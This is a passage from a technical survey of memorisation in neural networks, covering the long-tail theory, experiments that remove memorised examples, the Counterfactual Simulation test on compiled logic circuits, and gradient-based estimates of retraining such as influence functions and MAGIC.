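where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

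For 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$), $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten balanced classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

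The same reasoning shows when memorising is harmful. If one picture of a common kind of dog is labelled "cat", hundreds of similar pictures show that the label is wrong, and memorising it can only mislead the network about other such dogs. Memorising a wrong label makes sense only when the example is isolated and its label is still the best available guess. The argument therefore depends on most labels being right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorisation may reduce accuracy when label noise is high, and questions how far the theory's assumptions apply to typical datasets.

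The argument also assumes that what the network learns from one example carries over to others in its subpopulation. A feature learned from one dog can help with the next dog of that breed only if it also responds to the new dog. If it responds only to the training photograph, the network has fitted the label without learning anything that helps with other dogs.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* shows that memorised features can also help a model generalise when it combines them. For a linear model without label noise, the paper proves that training can recover almost all the features in the data, including many that appeared only once, and that the model then predicts well on combinations it has never seen. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, combining $t$ features that each appeared once adds an error of at most about $\sigma^2 t$.

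The researchers then trained networks to add up the values of three pictures, some of which were handwritten characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse if a strong penalty on large weights had prevented memorisation, or if they processed all three pictures as one. Looking only for near copies of a training example would miss this benefit of memorisation.

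### What happens when memorised examples are removed

The long-tail argument predicts that removing memorised examples will do more harm than removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, described earlier, supports this, and the SSLMem researchers ran a similar test on encoders. They trained an encoder on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, then fed its output to a simple classifier for three tasks, two of which involved other collections of photographs.

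| Network and task | Examples removed | Accuracy lost, most memorised removed | Accuracy lost, random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, ImageNet | about 32% | about 3.4 points | about 2.6 points |
| Encoder, ImageNet | 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Encoder, food photographs | 20,000 | 8.9 points | 5.8 points |
| Encoder, flower photographs | 20,000 | 8.6 points | 4.8 points |

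In the supervised case, the memorised examples are worth only 0.8 points more than random ones, so most are probably replaceable. The encoder results show that the benefit extends beyond the task and classes in the training data and, more weakly, to labelling every pixel of a scene and estimating depth.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of memorisation, because the most memorised images are also the most varied. An encoder trained without them has also seen a narrower range of images.

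Feldman and Zhang traced the benefit to particular test images. Using all 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks, they found 1,015 pairs of an influential training image and the test image it affected. These pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those 888, only one training image had an influence above the threshold of 0.15.

They then removed all the training images in these pairs, about 2% of the training set at most, and trained 100 new networks. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. As the theory predicts, the memorised images had helped with a few specific test images and done almost nothing for the rest.

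Part of this benefit comes from the way the dataset was built. In pairs with an influence above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series. These pairs made up less than a fifth of the total but a larger share of the influence. A network deployed on photographs unrelated to its training set would benefit less. Pairs with weaker influence are better evidence, since their pictures usually look alike without coming from the same series.

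There is less evidence from outside image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks with gradient-based estimates of influence, and the survey on the long tail counts its results as support. *SoK* adds that rare examples are likely to be memorised, but some have no significant effect on any test example.

### When the most memorised examples are noise

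In experiments, networks that learn from pictures and captions showed both useful and useless memorisation of the same training set. The best-known of these networks, CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text, and is trained so that the two give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation as how much more closely the outputs for a picture and its caption match in a model trained on that pair than in one that was not. When the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 pairs, those pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs.

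They then removed the most memorised pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and retrained the model. Removing up to about 100 pairs raised the accuracy of a classifier built on the image encoder. Removing more lowered it, and somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, accuracy fell below the level reached by removing pairs at random. On a sample of 75,000 pairs from a larger collection, accuracy fell below that level between 1,600 and 3,200 removed pairs.

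The researchers' explanation is that wrongly captioned pairs rank highest and are harmful, while the atypical but correct pairs just below them are useful. If so, we can't tell from a high memorisation score which kind a particular example is, even though the ranking roughly separates the two.

*MultiMem* reports a stronger harmful effect of memorisation in models that learn from three or four kinds of data at once. The most memorised examples were those whose sound, picture and text had little to do with one another, and models that memorised more were generally worse at retrieving the right item. Adding noise to the 5% most memorised examples during training raised retrieval accuracy from 36.9% to 43.3%, while adding the same noise to random examples raised it only to 37.2%. Removing the most memorised examples after training and then training a little longer also helped, as long as fewer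 than 500 were removed.

These results are compatible with the long-tail argument, which does not predict a benefit from memorising when many labels are wrong, because a mismatched caption is much like a wrong label. The argument is also compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that, with 10% of labels wrong, turning off the neurons reserved for single examples raised accuracy on new pictures. But the results do show that the SSLMem findings can't be generalised to mean that more memorisation always gives better features, since the outcome depends on which examples are memorised most.

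### Reading a low stability score

If a feature reappears in repeat runs on the original data but not in runs without certain examples, it depends on those examples. They may be noise or the only training data on a rare case. The score is the same either way, so we have to look at the examples to tell which.

Subset runs can narrow the search to a few training examples, and leave-one-out runs can confirm which of them the feature depends on. Suppose it depends on a single photograph of a dog. If the photograph shows a common breed under the wrong label, we can find the error by comparing it with other pictures of that breed, and the feature is probably harmful. If it is the only picture of its breed and the label is right, the feature may be worth keeping. We should also check the test set for near-duplicates of the photograph, which would make the feature look more useful than it is.

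We can't distinguish these cases by overall accuracy. In Feldman's example, failing to fit an image seen only once lowers accuracy by about $0.47/50{,}000$, or 0.001 percentage points. The standard deviation of accuracy between CIFAR-10 runs with different seeds was 0.15 points, about 160 times as large. We need new pictures of the same rare kind, such as other dogs of that breed. We can then check whether the feature responds to them, and whether networks trained with the original photograph classify them better than networks trained without it.

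When no such pictures are available, deleting the feature is risky, mainly for rare groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a few neurons, spread over several early layers, contributed more than others to memorising examples from minority groups. Removing every unstable feature could lower accuracy for those groups while hardly changing average accuracy.

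## Counterfactual Simulation inside one trained network

Counterfactual Simulation (CFS) needs only a trained network and its training data, which are often all we have when there is no budget for retraining. Chatterjee and Mishchenko, who introduced CFS, call such methods intrinsic, as opposed to extrinsic methods, which rely on a test set or on bounds derived from the model's complexity. An intrinsic method would help when data are too scarce to set any aside for testing, or when the training set may contain copies of test examples.

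### From a lookup table to a rare pattern

The purest memoriser is a lookup table, which stores every training input with its label and answers by finding an exact match. We can build one for handwritten digits out of logic gates, which take one or two bits (0 or 1) and output one bit. Each training picture has a detector, a group of gates that checks all the pixels and outputs 1 only if the whole picture matches. The table has ten outputs, one for each digit, and an output is 1 if any of the detectors for that digit outputs 1.

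When we feed in a training picture labelled "7", that picture's detector turns on, which turns on the output for 7. If no two training pictures are identical, no other training picture turns on that detector. If we set this detector to 0 while the picture passes through, no detector is on, so all ten outputs are 0. A table that had never stored the picture would give the same result, so the change imitates the picture's absence exactly. If we do this for every training picture, setting its own detector to 0 each time, training accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

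By contrast, a circuit that had learned something about sevens might contain a signal that is 1 whenever there is a horizontal stroke near the top. Thousands of training pictures have such a stroke, so no single picture accounts for the signal, and CFS does not change it.

To make this exact, let a signal $s$ be the output of one gate, and let $s(x_i)$ be its value on training example $x_i$. For each possible value $v$, count the examples that produce it:

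$$c_s(v)=\#\{\,i : s(x_i)=v\,\}.$$

The value $v$ is a rare pattern at threshold $l$ if $c_s(v)\le l$. Either 0 or 1 can be rare. For example, if a signal is 1 for all but three pictures, the value 0 is rare at a threshold of 3.

### Two passes through the circuit

The algorithm runs the training set through the circuit twice:

1. Run every example through the circuit and count how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1.
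2. Choose a threshold $l$ and mark every value that occurred on at most $l$ examples.
3. Run every example through again, from the inputs to the outputs. Whenever a signal takes a marked value, flip it and pass the flipped value on to the later gates.
4. Compute the training accuracy from the new outputs.

With $G$ gates and $n$ examples, the two passes take $2Gn$ gate evaluations, so the running time is linear in both $G$ and $n$. Testing each signal separately would take a pass for every gate. With 35 million gates and 60,000 pictures, $2Gn$ is 4.2 trillion. But each signal is a single bit, so an ordinary processor can evaluate a gate for 64 examples in one instruction. Chatterjee and Mishchenko report that each run took less than ten minutes and 2 GB of memory.

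Flipping all the rare signals together also exposes a memorised answer that has spare copies. If ten signals each respond only to the one-dog photograph, all ten flip at once, whereas switching off units one by one would miss them.

Repeating the second pass at higher thresholds gives a curve of training accuracy against $l$. For example, a model might answer 100 of its 1,000 training examples through signals unique to each, 200 through signals shared by groups of ten, and 700 through signals shared by hundreds. If it loses every answer whose signal we flip, its accuracy drops to 90% at $l=1$ and stays there until it drops to 70% at $l=10$. The curve therefore shows how many examples support the signals behind the model's answers.

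Only the low end of the curve is informative. The less common value of a binary signal occurs on at most half the examples, so at $l=n/2$ CFS will flip that value for every signal, however well the model generalises.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested the method on three networks for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained two on the true labels, one for two passes through the data (epochs) and the other for 100, and trained the third on random labels. They then compiled each network into logic gates. Multiplying two binary numbers can take hundreds of gates, so even these small networks became circuits of 35 to 52 million gates. They gave CFS only the circuit, without indicating which gates belonged to which neuron or layer.

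| Network | Fall in training accuracy at threshold 64 |
|---|---|
| True labels, 2 epochs | 1.4 points |
| True labels, 100 epochs | about 20 points |
| Random labels | about 45 points |

A threshold of 64 is about 0.1% of the training set, so CFS flipped only values that very few pictures produced. We would expect this order if longer training adds memorised examples and random labels force the network to memorise everything.

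The fall of 20 points doesn't imply that the 100-epoch network would do worse on new digits than the 2-epoch one. Longer training can improve the features that many pictures share while also making the network memorise more individual pictures. We would need a test set to find out which network was better.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko also trained networks on data in which half the labels were random, and found that these networks' curves crossed near 50%. When one curve starts above another and ends below it, the first model fits more of its training data but relies more on rare signals to do so. The height of the crossing is also suggestive, because a network that answered only from widely shared patterns would score about 55%. It would get the correctly labelled half right, along with the tenth of the random labels that are correct by chance. Chatterjee and Mishchenko see the crossing as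 support for the claim in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) that networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko compared CFS with untargeted noise, which disturbs signals whether or not their values are rare. This control is important because any damage to a network might hurt its memorised answers most, in which case rare values would not be special. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, added random noise to every unit of networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy faster than those trained on true labels. CFS therefore has to do more than rank a random-label network below a true-label one, since noise can do that too. A fair comparison would flip the same number of signals per example in both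 tests and check whether CFS still separated the networks more clearly.

### One function, two circuits

CFS operates on a circuit, so it can give different results for two circuits that compute the same function. Chatterjee and Mishchenko illustrate this problem with the Boolean function $f=a$, which outputs its input $a$. CFS leaves the function unchanged when it is written directly, but reduces a redundant form of it to 0.

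One such form, $f=(a\text{ and }b)\text{ or }(a\text{ and not }b)$, adds an irrelevant second input $b$. Suppose the training set contains each combination of $a$ and $b$ once, and the threshold is 1.

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and not $b$ | Output | Output after CFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, flipped to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, flipped to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

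In the direct form, $a$ is 0 twice and 1 twice, so neither value is rare and accuracy stays at 100%. In the redundant form, each "and" gate is on for only one example. CFS flips both, so the output is always 0 and accuracy falls to 50%. Yet the two circuits give identical answers on every input, so they must generalise equally well. Simplifying circuits before testing them would remove this redundancy, but no practical tool can guarantee finding the simplest form of a circuit with tens of millions of gates.

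The opposite error is more serious. An overfitted model can have a layout with few rare patterns. Suppose 65,536 training pictures have random yes-or-no labels, and each possible 16-bit string appears at the start of exactly one picture. A circuit can store all the labels and pick the right one with selectors, which pass on one of two values depending on a control bit. A first bank of 32,768 selectors uses the first bit to discard half the labels. A second bank uses the second bit to discard half of those left, and after 16 banks one label remains.

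This circuit is a lookup table that captures nothing about the pictures, but it has no rare signals. A selector in an early bank depends on so few bits that each setting of them occurs in thousands of pictures. In the later banks, each selector's output depends on so many random labels that it is 1 for about half the pictures. At a threshold of 64, training accuracy would stay at 100%. Chatterjee and Mishchenko therefore consider CFS unsuitable for adversarial settings, in which someone may have designed a model to pass.

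Nobody designed the MNIST networks to hide anything, but their circuits can mislead in another way, because each signal is one bit of a number, not a feature in the sense used so far. Suppose a fur neuron usually has a value between 0 and 100 but exceeds 127 on five unusually furry pictures. The bit worth 128 is then on for only those five pictures, so it counts as rare at a threshold of 5. Flipping it subtracts 128 from the neuron's value, and the resulting error has nothing to do with memorising. To test a feature, it may be better to count the examples that activate a whole neuron, much as UnitMem does, and then check which answers change when we switch the neuron off for those examples.

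Curves from different families of model aren't comparable either. Chatterjee and Mishchenko also applied CFS to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each training picture ends up in one leaf of each tree, and a leaf's signal is on only for the pictures that reach it. About half of a tree's nodes are leaves, so the node counts given earlier imply an average of fewer than nine of the 60,000 pictures per leaf for true labels and fewer than two for shuffled ones. Trees divide their data finely even when they generalise well, so both kinds of forest have many signals that are rare at a threshold of 64. We can compare one forest with another, or one network with another of the same architecture, but a forest's steeper curve isn't evidence that it has overfitted more than a network.

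### Do networks memorise by brute force?

About 90% of the examples in the random-label network had no signal unique to them, whereas every example has one in a lookup table built from detectors. Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that gradient descent doesn't memorise by brute force, even when the labels are random and can only be memorised. They think it builds its answers from patterns that several examples share, and that random forests do something similar.

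The selector circuit is a reason for caution, because it memorises by brute force without any unique signals. More generally, 16 signals that are each on for half the examples have enough combinations to give each of 60,000 pictures its own code. The 90% figure therefore rules out a lookup table in which each example has its own detector, but not one that identifies examples by combinations of common signals. Gradient descent seems unlikely to produce anything as orderly as a bank of selectors, though it could well use combinations in a messier way.

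*Reason to Rote* (2025) has newer evidence about how this might happen. It compares a model's neurons before and after the model memorised noisy labels. Each neuron responded to largely the same inputs in both versions, but activation patterns that had been smooth, with clear boundaries, became noisier. This suggests that the model stored the wrong labels by slightly disturbing neurons it already used for the general task, which fits Chatterjee and Mishchenko's view that networks reuse common patterns. A search for rare values could easily miss this form of memorising.

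### Flipping a signal compared with retraining

CFS is attractive as a substitute for retraining because flipping a rare signal imitates removing the few training examples that produce it. The imitation is exact for the lookup table but only an analogy for networks, and Chatterjee and Mishchenko did not check it against actual retraining in any of their eight experiments.

The linear model from the first section is simple enough to check by hand. In its "real" dataset, the first example's private input contributes 0.2 to the prediction of 1 for that example and nothing to any other, so it corresponds to a rare signal. Setting this contribution to zero lowers the prediction to 0.8, compared with 0.75 after retraining without the example. In the "random" dataset, both methods give a prediction of 0. Editing the trained model captures most of the effect in this case, but it doesn't account for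 how the remaining weights would change during retraining.

In a deep network, that adjustment can be much larger, because a retrained network may learn to reach the same answer in another way. Suppose a network uses a signal unique to one odd photograph of a bee, and flipping that signal makes its answer wrong. A network trained without the photograph would not have the signal, but it might still label the photograph correctly by recognising the bee's stripes, which other bees share. The original network may recognise stripes too, but flipping the signal also gives the later gates a combination of values that never occurred in training, and this alone can change the answer. In such cases, CFS overstates how much the network depends on the photograph.

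CFS can also understate this dependence. Random labels show this, because we know the result of retraining without doing it. Nothing in the other examples predicts a random label, so a network trained without a given picture would produce that picture's label only about one time in ten. If the original network fitted 90% of its labels, the average memorisation score would be about 0.8. But at a threshold of 1, CFS doesn't affect the roughly 90% of examples that have no unique signal, so accuracy can fall by at most about 10 percentage points. Even at a threshold of 64, accuracy fell by only 45 points. An answer can therefore depend entirely on one training example and still be unchanged by CFS at a low threshold. CFS comes closer to measuring how a network stores its answers than whether it needed the examples.

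Comparing CFS directly with retraining would not be hard. For each training example, we could record the lowest threshold at which CFS changes the network's answer, and check whether examples with low thresholds also have high memorisation scores in subset runs. With the fast recipe for CIFAR-10, training the 4,000 networks needed for those scores would take a few hours.

Maini and colleagues ran a similar check with a different edit, judging it against wrong labels instead of retraining. They counted how many channels they had to switch off to change the network's answer on a picture, and treated a low count as a sign that the picture was mislabelled. A mislabelled picture ranked as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one with a probability of about 0.89, compared with 0.87 for a method based on when the network learned each picture and 0.93 for one based on how soon it forgot the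 picture afterwards. Edits to a trained network can therefore help find memorised examples. But wrong labels are an easy target, and the result doesn't establish that such an edit predicts the effect of retraining on an unusual but correctly labelled picture.

CFS has had little follow-up, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Chatterjee's *Coherent Gradients* (2020) attributes generalisation to agreement between the gradients of similar examples. It lists six earlier observations that this idea might explain, including the CFS finding that gradient descent detects common patterns even in randomly labelled data. It replicates three of the six but leaves the CFS finding for future work.

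### Other tests without new data

Before CFS, *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) pursued the same aim by compressing a layer's activations. It approximated them as combinations of a few non-negative patterns and measured how much accuracy the network lost. The more individually a layer treats pictures of the same class, the fewer of those pictures a few patterns can describe. Principal component analysis, a more familiar compression method, was less effective as a test because it preserved enough of the variation for good accuracy even with few components.

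Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched off units in random order and measured how quickly training accuracy fell. They tested whether this measure of robustness could replace a held-out set when choosing between networks. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various training settings, the rank correlation between robustness and test accuracy was 0.914. When they used robustness to choose from random selections of 48 settings, they picked the best one only 13% of the time but one of the top five 83% of the time. On average, the chosen network's accuracy was about one percentage point below the best.

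Their experiments also exposed a weakness in the test, since a memorising network can look sound when the damage is light. Networks trained on random labels with dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the units at each training step, withstood damage up to about that share and then deteriorated quickly. A memorising network can achieve this by keeping just enough copies of its information. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also made networks much more robust. As with CFS, comparisons are most reliable between networks built and trained in similar ways.

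A public competition later tested such methods on a larger scale. Each entry was a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, meant to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). Training accuracy was of little use for predicting the gap, because the organisers had trained every network until it fitted its data closely. Networks with the same architecture could still differ by as much as 20% in accuracy on new data. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the competition used 550 networks, covering eight tasks and six image collections. The organisers kept four of the tasks for the final ranking, so an entry tuned to the development networks could still fail.

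*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) did well on this benchmark with a simple approach that doesn't examine the network's internals. It trains an image generator on the same training set and tests the network on the generated images. The benchmark's rules allow this because everything comes from the training data, but the method tests only outputs, so it can't identify which features are at fault.

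Later work on predicting the gap has set less strict limits on what a method may use. Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, calculate a measure from how the weights change during training. Its rank correlation with the gap (Kendall's tau) was 0.680 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.613 for the best of the older measures they tested. On a collection of photographed house numbers, it scored 0.672, slightly below the 0.676 of one older measure. The method needs no test data, but it needs a record of the training run, which someone who has only the finished network won't have.

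Measures that use only the finished network can be unreliable in ways that a single correlation does not show. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed one training setting at a time, in ways that barely affected test error, and found that many well-known measures were less stable than the error. One of them, the path norm, combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. Reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as they corrupted more of the labels. Another measure was more stable but gave almost the same values for easy and difficult image datasets.

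CFS would benefit from the same kind of audit. We could train several networks to similar test accuracy with different learning rates or optimisers, and see whether their curves at low thresholds agree. If the curves differed as much as those for 2 and 100 epochs, the fall in accuracy would be better evidence of the effect of training settings than of overfitting.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko think any bound on the generalisation gap derived from CFS would be vacuous, meaning too weak to rule out performance no better than guessing. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that this difficulty is general. They consider estimates of a model's error that use only the training set and the function the model computes. If the model family can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the training set has at most $d/2$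 examples, no such estimate can reliably come within about 1/8 of the true error across all training procedures and data sources.

A simplified case shows where 1/8 comes from. Suppose all $d$ inputs are equally likely and the training set contains half of them. Two models fit the training set perfectly. One also labels the unseen half correctly, so its error is 0. The other labels the unseen half arbitrarily and gets about half of it wrong, so its error is about 1/4. Since we know nothing about the unseen labels, we can't tell which model we have. The safest estimate of the error is therefore the midpoint, 1/8, which is off by about 1/8 in either case.

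The theorem doesn't apply directly to CFS, which uses the circuit as well as the function, and the circuit might reveal something about how training produced the answers. But in a second theorem, Gastpar and colleagues prove that a training procedure which learns certain families of functions well cannot also have an error estimate that is accurate for every source of data, even if the estimate uses a complete description of the procedure. If training involves no randomness, that description and the training set together determine the finished circuit, and therefore everything that CFS uses.

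Neither result prevents CFS from working on ordinary photographs, because both concern guarantees that must hold for every source of data, including sources whose labels are unrelated to the images. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which data sources or training procedures a bound is meant for. CFS could sensibly start with networks of one architecture, trained by gradient descent on natural images and compiled into circuits in the same way.

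## Estimating the effect of retraining from gradients

CFS changes the signals in a trained network but not its weights, so it can't show what the weights would have been without one training example. Gradients let us estimate this without retraining. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. We can use the gradient of one example's loss and the gradient of a hidden feature to estimate roughly how the example moved the weights and how that changed the feature.

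### An influence function for a hidden feature

The classical tool is the influence function from statistics. Researchers usually apply it to the loss on a test example, but the derivation works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. Let $\phi(w)$ be the value of a hidden feature on a chosen input when the network has weights $w$. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on training example $i$, $R(w)$ the average loss over all $n$ examples, and $\hat w$ the trained weights.

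1. Give example $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(w)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(w)$. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$.
2. At the new minimum $w_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero: $\nabla R(w_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i(w_\varepsilon)=0$.
3. Approximate this near $\hat w$, where $\nabla R$ is also zero. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, then $H(w_\varepsilon-\hat w)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)\approx 0$.
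4. Solve for the movement of the weights: $w_\varepsilon-\hat w\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)$.
5. Multiply by the feature's gradient and set $\varepsilon=-1/n$:

$$\phi_{\text{without }i}-\phi_{\text{with }i}\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\hat w)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat w).$$

Removing example $i$ shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss on that example. The inverse Hessian makes this shift larger in directions where the average loss curves little and smaller where it curves sharply, and $\nabla\phi$ converts the shift into a change in the feature. Published formulas often have a minus sign because they describe adding weight to an example.

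The estimate follows one network to a nearby minimum, so neuron 17 before retraining corresponds to neuron 17 afterwards, and we don't have to match neurons between networks. For the same reason, the estimate gives no information about networks trained from other seeds.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, but practitioners often stop earlier. It also assumes that the Hessian $H$ has an inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that deep networks violate this, because their weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. This is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the trained weights, so the estimate describes a network retrained with a penalty that a real counterfactual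 run would not have.

Even an invertible Hessian would be far too large to compute, since it has one entry for every pair of weights. A popular approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. Some of the approximation's error remains no matter how much data we use to fit it.

Influence functions also ignore the order of training, so a single estimate at the end would miss changes in an example's influence along the way. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to associate animals and plants with their properties. The "dog" example helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but made "sparrow" harder to learn later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed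 a similar pattern, and removing an example only during its period of greatest estimated influence had the largest effect.

The most serious problem for our test is that the formula treats removing an example as a small change. When a network fits an example exactly, the gradient of a squared-error loss on that example is zero, so the estimated influence is zero for every feature, even a memorising feature that depends entirely on that example. In the "random" four-example dataset from the first section, retraining without the first example changes its private weight from 1 to 0, but the formula predicts no change. That prediction would be correct if the example were only given slightly less weight in the loss, because the model would still fit it.

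Published comparisons with retraining are discouraging even for outputs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) compares predicted losses on test examples with the actual losses after retraining without random 1% subsets of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was only about 0.25 for EK-FAC and TRAK, another method that uses compressed gradients. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, neither did better than guessing. The test was demanding because each prediction had to match a single run rather than an average over seeds.

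### Testing the estimate on internal units

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to units inside language models and then retrained the models. They used a score for how well a unit performed its function, rather than a test loss, and restricted the Hessian to that unit's own weights. They mainly studied induction heads, components that help a model continue repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in a passage, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

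In models with 14 to 160 million weights, they scored every training sequence from the period when the head formed, about a million per model. They then repeated that part of training with the same seed and data order, but ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, which made up at most about 10% of the total. The head formed later or more weakly, whereas ignoring the same number of random sequences had little effect. Duplicating the high-scoring sequences made the head form sooner. Many of these sequences were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML.

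This is good evidence that the scores identify groups of training examples that matter to an internal unit. But it tests only the direction of the effect for large groups, not whether the predicted size is right for one example. Heads in the altered runs eventually reached similar strength, and induction still developed when the researchers ignored 95% of the sequences in one period. In our terms, the feature is fairly stable, because the high-scoring sequences mainly affected when it formed, not whether it did.

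The estimate restricts the Hessian to one unit, so it leaves out any effect an example has on an induction head by changing an earlier layer that feeds it. In the largest retrained model, some heads stopped behaving as induction heads under the interventions, possibly because others took over, so a score for one head can misrepresent what happens to the mechanism as a whole. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to features from sparse autoencoders, but only inspected the top-scoring examples and did not retrain.

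### Following the training path

Unrolled differentiation avoids assuming that training reached a minimum. It follows the effect of an example through the steps that the reference run actually took. Suppose that step $t$ subtracts $\eta_t$ times the summed gradients of the examples in its batch. Leaving example $i$ out of step $s$ displaces the weights by $\eta_s\nabla\ell_i(w_s)$. Each later step then changes this displacement according to the curvature of the loss at that point, which gives

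$$\Delta\phi\;\approx\;\eta_s\,\nabla\phi(w_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla\ell_i(w_s),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and later steps stand further to the left in the product. If the training run used the example several times, we add up the contributions.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked estimates of this kind by leaving an example out of a single update and finishing the run. They found that much of the error came from applying a formula for plain gradient descent to runs that used AdamW, a more complicated procedure that is now standard. For the language model GPT-2 at a medium learning rate, correcting this raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.43 to 0.83. For a small image network, the corrected correlation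 was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.09 at a rate 100 times higher. Agreement was also worse for examples used early in training, because the approximation errors accumulated over more steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, gives every training example an adjustable weight and computes the exact derivative of the measured quantity with respect to those weights, through the whole training run. It starts from the gradient of that quantity at the end of training and works backwards through every step, reconstructing earlier states of the network from a small number of saved ones. This technique comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which used it on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

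MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for older methods, and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Its accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the derivative describes only small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one derivative is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset.

However, these tests measured losses on test examples, so they don't show that the method works for a feature that has memorised a training example. The "random" dataset shows why it might not. Suppose the first example's private weight moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 at each step. The table shows the actual change in this weight when we remove the example, alongside the two estimates.

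| Training steps | Actual change | Exact derivative through the run | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 10 | −0.65 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| 50 | −0.99 | −0.03 | −0.005 |

After one training step, the derivative is exactly right, but the influence function is far off because it assumes that training has finished. After 50 steps, both estimates are close to zero, even though removing the example would eliminate almost all of the learned weight. Slightly reducing how much the example counts in training only delays the fit, and long training makes up for the delay. A low influence score is therefore not evidence that a feature is stable.

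Long runs also cause numerical problems. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models learning arithmetic from scratch. In a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% for each step the calculation went back through training. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by at least $10^{52}$, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{38}$. About 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance.

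The method worked much better over short stretches of training. In a larger model, its predictions for four 100-step windows had typical correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of retraining from the start of the window. In the smaller model, the correlation for one 400-step window was −0.08, although that window also used smaller batches. MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that this can take work to achieve. One of their remedies is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the method can't detect a feature's dependence on data from those steps.

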